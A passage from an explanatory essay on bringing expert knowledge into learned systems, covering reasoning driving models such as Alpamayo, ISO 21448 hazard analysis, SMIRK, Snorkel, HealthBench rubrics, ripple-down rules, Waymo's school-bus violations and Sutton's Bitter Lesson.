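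Huang and colleagues also trained a driving model on the same clips with and without the explanations. With all three kinds of explanation, its planning score rose from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, and the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. Nothing else differed between the versions, so this is good evidence that the explanations helped. However, Motional's collaborators designed the test, and half of the non-safety part of the score measured similarity to the recorded driver. The test also only compared the model's plans with recordings, and the model never drove.

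On NAVSIM, a test of more ordinary driving, the model trained only on nuReasoning's rare scenes scored 72.7, while the same design trained on NAVSIM's own data scored 82.0. Differences in cameras and scoring may explain some of the gap, but a developer would still be wise to keep ordinary driving in the training data.

### Driving models that reason in words

The explanations helped even though the model did not write any while driving. When Huang and colleagues trained a version to write out its reasoning before planning, it scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for the corresponding version that planned directly. Writing out the reasoning also increased the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. A car at 45 miles per hour travels about 34 metres in 1.7 seconds.

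NVIDIA makes much stronger claims for reasoning. In January, NVIDIA (2026) said its new Alpamayo family of open driving models would help developers build vehicles that act with "humanlike judgment". The models produce a written explanation and a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reasoning reduced planning error in challenging scenes by 12 per cent, from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. The error was measured using only the best of six plans for each scene, but a real car has to choose a plan without knowing which is best.

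The same report claims that, in 75 simulated scenarios, reasoning cut the rate of driving off the road by 35 per cent and the rate of close encounters with other road users by 25 per cent. The off-road rate fell from 17 per cent (±3 points) to 11 per cent (±2 points), or from about 13 scenarios to 8. The close-encounter rate fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margins of error. A distance-based score that counted only the close encounters for which the car was responsible barely changed.

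*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports how independent researchers, mostly at European universities, tested later Alpamayo models on the test portion of their own collection of a thousand unusual scenes. A plan like an expert's scored up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, a safe one that ignored the route instruction up to 4, and a crash 0. The table shows the results for four driving models that reason. The last column gives the share of scenes in which a model's plan matched every action it had stated.

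| Model | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Plan matched reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |

Three models that do not reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52, so the Alpamayo models were clearly better, though still far from expert driving. The Alpamayo models' written reasoning apparently did not cause their lead, since removing it did not make them worse. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on data from 80,000 hours of driving, and differences in data and model size could explain much of the lead. Learning from explanations may still have helped, as in the nuReasoning experiment.

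Models that reason in words also show no clear advantage in Waymo's public ranking. Poutine, the best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, reasons in words and scored 7.99, but its developers had used the raters' score as the reward in training. A model without written reasoning scored 7.78, ahead of two others that reason.

When a model's reasoning and plan disagreed, the reasoning was usually better. The independent researchers had a simple program carry out the actions each model had stated, and this improved the scores of eight of the ten models they tested. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose plans were better than their reasoning. Alpamayo's reasoning could therefore mislead an engineer who read it to find out how the model would treat a person lying in the road.

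According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*, NVIDIA designed the largest Alpamayo model as a teacher for smaller models that run on a vehicle's computer, so it may never drive a car. Making a model smaller can remove what it has learned about rare cases, so the developer would have to test the smaller model on those cases again.

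## Bringing expert knowledge into learned systems

Someone has to think of a rare case before developers can search driving logs for it or give it more weight in training. Specialists can help identify these cases, and they can also add knowledge later, when people label the data, while the model trains, or after it has given an answer.

### Hazards, data requirements and tests

Carmakers already have a procedure for collecting such knowledge. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as software mistaking a man on the ground for debris. Engineers list the ways the car could cause harm and look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), a triggering condition and an operational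 situation together make a test scenario. For example, the triggering condition might be a person lying under a coat, and the operational situation might be driving at 45 miles per hour on an unlit road.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies hazard analysis to a pedestrian about to step out from between parked cars. The hazard is injury to a vulnerable road user, the hazardous event is a collision, and the safety goal is to prevent such collisions. That goal is too general to train or test a model against.

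In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) identified two hazards for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The system could miss a pedestrian or brake unnecessarily. They limited misses to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and false detections to one per thousand images within 80 metres. They then derived requirements for the training data. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at every speed from standing still to 15 kilometres an hour.

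SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues state that the system is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. The table shows how three of the requirements could change if an expert mentioned such people, though its right-hand column is invented.

| Step | SMIRK's requirement | Version for people on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Recognise pedestrians in any upright pose | Also recognise people who are sitting, crouching or lying |
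| Data | Show every angle from which the camera could see an upright pedestrian | Also show people lying along and across the lane, face up and face down, with and without a covering |
| Test | Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | Apply the same limit to people on the ground separately |

Without the separate limit, a system could miss every person on the ground and still meet the overall limit if such people made up 1 per cent of the pedestrians in the test and the system missed no more than 6 per cent of the others. A developer would need about 42 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 7 per cent of people on the ground.

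The orchard researchers effectively followed this procedure when they placed mannequins in the path of their vehicles, and their results suggest that it can help.

Written requirements also provide a readable record of what a learned system is meant to cover. An assessor can read SMIRK's specification and see that it omits people on the ground, as an engineer could with a knowledge base. But the specification may also have unintended gaps. Borg and colleagues took their list of pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

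No procedure can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Madala and Do explain in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown ones, and into hazardous and harmless ones. Developers should shrink both hazardous groups and enlarge the known, harmless one. Because some scenarios will remain unknown, the standards also call for evidence that these are rare, and for a way to learn from them as they occur. Developers must therefore still wait for failures to reveal the hazards that nobody foresaw, as with ripple-down rules.

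### Labelling functions and rubrics

Specialists can label data faster by writing labelling functions, short programs that each label some of the examples and abstain on the rest. One function might label an object "person" if a heat camera shows that it is warm. The records in the pneumonia project had a column for asthma, so a doctor could have written a function that labelled every patient with asthma as needing hospital care, whether or not the patient survived.

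Snorkel, a system developed at Stanford University, combines the votes of many such functions. It can estimate how accurate they are without knowing any correct labels. Suppose that three functions choose between "person" and "debris", make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on both. If function *i* is right with probability *a*ᵢ, let *b*ᵢ = 2*a*ᵢ − 1. The rate at which functions *i* and *j* agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is then *e*ᵢⱼ = *b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, which gives

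*b*₁² = *e*₁₂*e*₁₃/*e*₂₃

If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of images, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, the three differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *b*₁ is 0.8, so function 1 is right 90 per cent of the time.

Snorkel's developers reported in 2017 that specialists using it built models 2.8 times faster, and improved predictive performance by an average of 45.5 per cent, compared with seven hours of labelling by hand. But rare cases may not share in the average improvement, and the estimate of a function's accuracy is least reliable for them. If a function votes on only 100 images, chance typically moves its agreement rate by up to 5 percentage points. The functions may also share a mistake. If two of them look for an upright outline, both will label a fallen man "debris", and the method will treat the expert's correct function as the inaccurate one.

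Specialists often write grading rubrics for language models, which list what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion can also subtract points. For example, an answer might earn 5 points for advising rest and 5 for suggesting a normally suitable painkiller, but score zero overall because it loses 10 points if the painkiller is dangerous with a medicine the patient takes.

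A rubric lets a doctor decide how much an exception matters, whereas in ordinary training its weight depends on how often it appears. But this advantage largely disappears when a developer averages scores over all 5,000 conversations, because failing one completely lowers the average by only 0.02 percentage points. DiSorbo and colleagues' experiments on policy exceptions come closest to measuring an effect here, although they used explanations from non-specialists rather than rubrics.

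### Constraints and edited models

Developers can also build knowledge into the model. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to combine learned models with existing knowledge, such as laws of physics and databases of facts. One is to add a term to the training loss that penalises the model for breaking a rule.

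In the invented pneumonia records, 5.6 per cent of patients with asthma died, compared with 9.2 per cent of the others. Suppose a doctor adds a rule that asthma must never lower the estimated risk. A model that uses no other variables then fits the records best by giving both groups the overall death rate of 8.9 per cent. It no longer treats asthma as protective, but its estimate for patients with asthma is still far below their 20 per cent death rate with ordinary care.

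An additive model allows a more direct correction because it shows each variable's contribution separately. The contributions add up to the log-odds of death, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In this example, patients without asthma have log-odds of −2.29, and asthma contributes −0.54. The table shows the effect of editing that contribution by hand.

| Contribution of asthma | Estimated risk for patients with asthma |
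|---|---|
| −0.54, as learned | 5.6% |
| 0, so that asthma makes no difference | 9.2% |
| +0.81, as with ordinary care | 18.6% |

If the hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 8 per cent, either edit would keep the average patient with asthma in hospital. But a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may not know that the right number is 0.81. That number comes from death rates under ordinary care, which the original database could not show.

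Both edits also make the model less accurate on the hospital's own records, so a developer who picked the version with the best test score would undo the doctor's correction. To keep the correction, someone has to decide beforehand that the test measures the wrong thing.

### Rules that override a model

The simplest way to add an exception is to leave the model alone and write a rule that changes its output. SMIRK has a small rule engine that rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. Such rules are easy to read and take effect immediately. They can also do harm, as when Uber's programmed one-second delay held back emergency braking in Tempe.

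As the number of rules grows, developers need a way to settle conflicts between them. Madzime's *Toward a Defeasible Semantics for Symbolic Classifiers* studies classifiers in which the most specific applicable rule wins. If one rule predicts label 1 when *a* is true, and another predicts label 0 when *a* and *b* are both true, the second is an exception to the first and overrides it. If the second rule required only *b*, neither would be more specific, and the classifier would give no answer when *a* and *b* were both true.

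The earlier example of a man in a dark coat under a bridge is a conflict of this kind, because neither the rule about long, low shapes nor the rule about dark patches is an exception to the other. Under Madzime's scheme, the program would return no decision, which is better than returning a wrong one without warning. An expert could then add a rule for long, low, dark shapes under bridges.

Madzime extracted rules of this form from decision trees and tested them on three public collections. On breast cancer data, an average of 13 rules reached 94.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.7 per cent for an ordinary decision tree. On bank marketing data, 38 rules reached 89.7 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a tree with more than 6,000. However, 88.3 per cent of the bank's cases belonged to one class, so a program that always chose that class would have done nearly as well as the 38 rules.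 The tree had a higher F1 score, which here gave both classes equal weight (0.679 compared with 0.620), so the smaller rule set may have lost some accuracy on the less common class. The experiment shows that the format works, but it doesn't show what experts could add, because the exceptions also came from the data.

### Experts working with a learning program

An expert and a learning program can also build the rules together. *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts* (Webb, 1996) describes one such program, The Knowledge Factory. It derives rules from cases and shows the expert which cases each rule gets right and wrong. The expert can edit a rule, mark it "good" so that the program will never change it, or mark it "bad" so that the program deletes it. An expert who knows that a rule is wrong but cannot say how to fix it can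 enter a counterexample. The expert can also add an attribute, which the program sets to "unknown" in all existing cases.

The expert is most useful when the data don't determine which rule to choose. In a small example from Webb, three different rules separate five positive cases from five negative ones perfectly, so the program must choose among them arbitrarily. In a larger example, one rule had 32,768 alternatives that covered the same positive cases and no more negative ones. The thyroid specialist faced this problem on a small scale with case 41.

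Webb thought that a learning program could not be expected to produce perfectly accurate rules unless the training data contained every relevant combination of factors, however rare. In his first test, he gave 16 computer science students some background knowledge and 250 cases from an artificial medical problem, and asked them to build an expert system. They rated the program they used 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use. The test did not measure whether experts could supply the combinations missing from the data, and Webb did not compare the program with any other method.

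*Experimental evaluation of integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition*, a later study, reports that combining the two approaches can make a knowledge base more accurate and reduce the time needed to build it. Users also found the combined method less difficult. This is better evidence that the two sources of knowledge complement each other. But the gain in accuracy may have come from the program improving the common rules, so it does not show that users contributed rare exceptions.

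Language models can now interview people to elicit their knowledge. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model ask people open-ended questions, or show them borderline cases, to learn what they wanted from tasks such as recommending articles. The answers often predicted people's judgements better than instructions they had written themselves, and the questions raised points they had not anticipated, as a good knowledge engineer hopes to do. However, the people were describing their own preferences, and the study scored average agreement with their judgements. A test for exceptions would have the model interview specialists and count how many cases they mentioned from a list of known but unusual ones.

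### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

A program may still detect that a case is unlike earlier ones even if nobody has thought of it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a simple method that Compton and others tested in 1996 on ripple-down rules. For each path through the rules, the program records every value that has occurred for each attribute, or the lowest and highest values if the attribute is numeric. If a new case follows the same path but has a value outside the recorded set or range, the program warns the expert to check the conclusion.

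The program would have warned about case 41, whose patient was sick, because the only earlier patient whom rule 25.11 had diagnosed was not.

Compton and colleagues tested the method on 21,822 of the Garvan thyroid cases. They started with no rules and replaced the human expert with a program that supplied corrections from a set of induced rules. The table shows their results for this and two other problems. Except in the second row, the simulated expert corrected every error, including those without a warning.

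| Problem | Errors without a warning | Unnecessary warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid diagnosis | 8% | |
| Thyroid diagnosis, correcting only errors with a warning | 14% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames | 19% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 14% |

The second row is closest to real use, where an expert checks only what the program flags. The system was wrong on 2.8 per cent of cases, or about 610. It flagged about 525 of these, missed about 85, and gave about 3,270 false alarms, or roughly six of every seven warnings. An expert would have had to check about 3,800 cases instead of 21,822.

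The researchers examined the 47 errors that the program failed to warn about when every error was corrected, and found that nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal result does not change the diagnosis, but several together can. The program gave no warning because each value had occurred before on its own. Tic-tac-toe is harder for the same reason, because a cross in one square means little without the contents of the others. Checking pairs of attributes would catch more of these combinations but would also raise more false alarms.

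The thyroid figures overstate how well the method detects true exceptions. The correct answers in the experiment came from the old expert system, GARVAN-ES1, so an exception missing from its rules could not count as an error. In an earlier trial, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules by hand, and the program warned about every error. But it also gave unnecessary warnings on about 40 per cent of cases, partly because the records contained many irrelevant tests. The expert said he could dismiss most of them for obvious reasons. For example, if a hormone level already indicates an underactive thyroid, a higher level than any seen before only makes the diagnosis more certain.

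Dazeley and Kang tried to reduce both kinds of mistake with a small neural network that learns which combinations of rules tend to lead to errors. In their paper in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (collected by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004), they claim that the system could predict almost every error and rarely gave a false warning. They called the study preliminary. It used a simulated expert and randomly generated data, which may be much more regular than patients' records.

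Modern detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the same idea with learned features. Some measure how densely other examples surround an input, like the rareness score that Waymo's researchers used to choose examples for labelling. Others use the model's confidence or the agreement between several models. In each case a developer sets a threshold, and lowering it catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

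The number of false alarms per useful warning rises steeply as unfamiliar inputs become rarer. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 50,000 ordinary ones, or more than 500 false alarms for each useful warning. Compton's method produced only about six false alarms per useful warning because the errors it looked for were much more common.

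The same choice arises over when a language model should abstain. In the *Know2Guess* tests, one model abstained every time it should have, but it also declined many more of the questions it was expected to answer.

A car's software can also be unreliable when no single input looks strange. In Madala and Do's examples, the software detects a pedestrian in one frame but misses them in the next, or the laser scanner detects a pedestrian but the software gives priority to the cameras. Both disagreements could serve as warnings. In Tempe, a rule to slow down whenever an object's label kept changing could have slowed the car without the software recognising Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

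### A safe fallback

A warning helps only if a safe action can follow it. In a pathology laboratory, the computer can hold back the report until a specialist has read it, and an hour's delay usually does little harm. A car has to act reasonably within seconds, even though the software cannot identify what its sensors have detected. Slowing down early is often suitable, but stopping may not be, for instance on a level crossing.

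SMIRK shows how the choice of fallback can endanger the people a safety check should protect. When its detector finds a pedestrian in the car's path, a second program checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK is meant to reject images that don't, which makes braking for unfamiliar cases less likely. The training images show only upright people, so even if the detector recognised a man lying in the road, the second program might well reject the image.

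Borg and colleagues chose this design because they judged that a driver can usually still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. A driverless car has no driver to brake for the missed pedestrian, so the same hazard analysis would favour slowing down for an unfamiliar object. Developers who reused the component without repeating the analysis could easily overlook this.

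If the fallback is a person, that person needs enough time and information to take over, and the operator in Tempe had neither. Too many false alarms can also leave a person unready to take over, because people stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always wrong.

### Stopping for a school bus

American drivers learn to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, even if the lane beside it is clear. This rule is an exception to the ordinary rules about passing stopped vehicles. It has its own exception in most states, where oncoming drivers need not stop if a median separates them from the bus. All of this is in the drivers' handbooks, so nobody had to interview an expert to learn it.

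Waymo's cars nevertheless broke the rule repeatedly. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car stop and then drive around the front of a school bus that was letting children off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position.

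The Austin, Texas, school district had recorded about 20 illegal passes by early December. That month Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars, which it had already updated. The district reported more violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation too. The March 2026 news report that Koopman cites, about a district's unsuccessful attempt to help train the cars, is consistent with these events.

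Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case, if correct, suggests that the car had a rule but did not recognise that it applied. The chance that a car stops correctly is

P(stops) = P(recognises that the rule applies) × P(stops | recognises it)

If the software recognises 99 per cent of stopped school buses with their signals on, it will illegally pass one in every hundred, even if it always obeys the rule against passing them. A stricter override rule would not help, because it would depend on the same recognition.

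A human driver might have stayed put even without seeing the lights, because a yellow bus standing at an angle in the road in the afternoon, with children around it, suggests what is happening. A developer could write some of this knowledge down as a rule, for example that the car should treat any stationary school bus as though its signals were on unless it can see that they are off. The car would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses, but waiting would be a safer fallback than proceeding.

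School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so rarity alone does not explain the failures well. Still, each car may have encountered few of them, and angle, traffic and road layout combine in many ways. It isn't publicly known how much of the fault lay in recognition, in the planning software or in the training data. But the failures do show that a car may break a written rule even after its software has been corrected in response to earlier failures.

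### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known argument against putting expert knowledge into learned systems. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build in what people know. This helped at first but later held progress back, and search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, eventually worked far better. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than what people have already discovered.

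Pedestrian detection offers some evidence that varied training data can help more than designs tailored to the problem. Wörmann and colleagues describe work by Hasan and others, who tested detectors on image collections that the detectors had not trained on. General-purpose detectors did better than those designed for pedestrians when the training collections were large and varied. Such collections come from the web and surveillance cameras as well as from cars, and probably contain more poses and more partly hidden people. Other support for learning from data rather than relying on expert-written rules comes from the burden of maintaining XCON's rules and from the soybean experiment, in which induced rules did better than the experts' own.

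The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still supply much of the knowledge in successful learned systems by designing the networks and by collecting and labeling the data. Hasan's result is consistent with this, because someone had to assemble the varied collections, and the detectors improved further when the researchers trained them on general images first and driving images last.

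Sutton's examples also differ from the cases that matter most here. A program can play itself at Go millions of times, and the rules determine who won. More computing power cannot supply the treatment column missing from the pneumonia records, or produce a convincing person on the ground in a simulator built from footage that shows no one on the ground.

Sutton's objection applies well to hand-designed features, such as a pedestrian detector's upright templates, which better data and larger models tend to make unnecessary or even harmful. It applies much less to a hazard list, a rubric or a separate test for detecting people on the ground, because these specify what the model has to get right and leave it free to learn in whatever way works best. Sutton could reply that a sufficiently capable system will eventually compile the hazard list itself. A language model can already suggest many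 of the entries, since people have written about them, but a developer still needs a specialist to check for missing ones.
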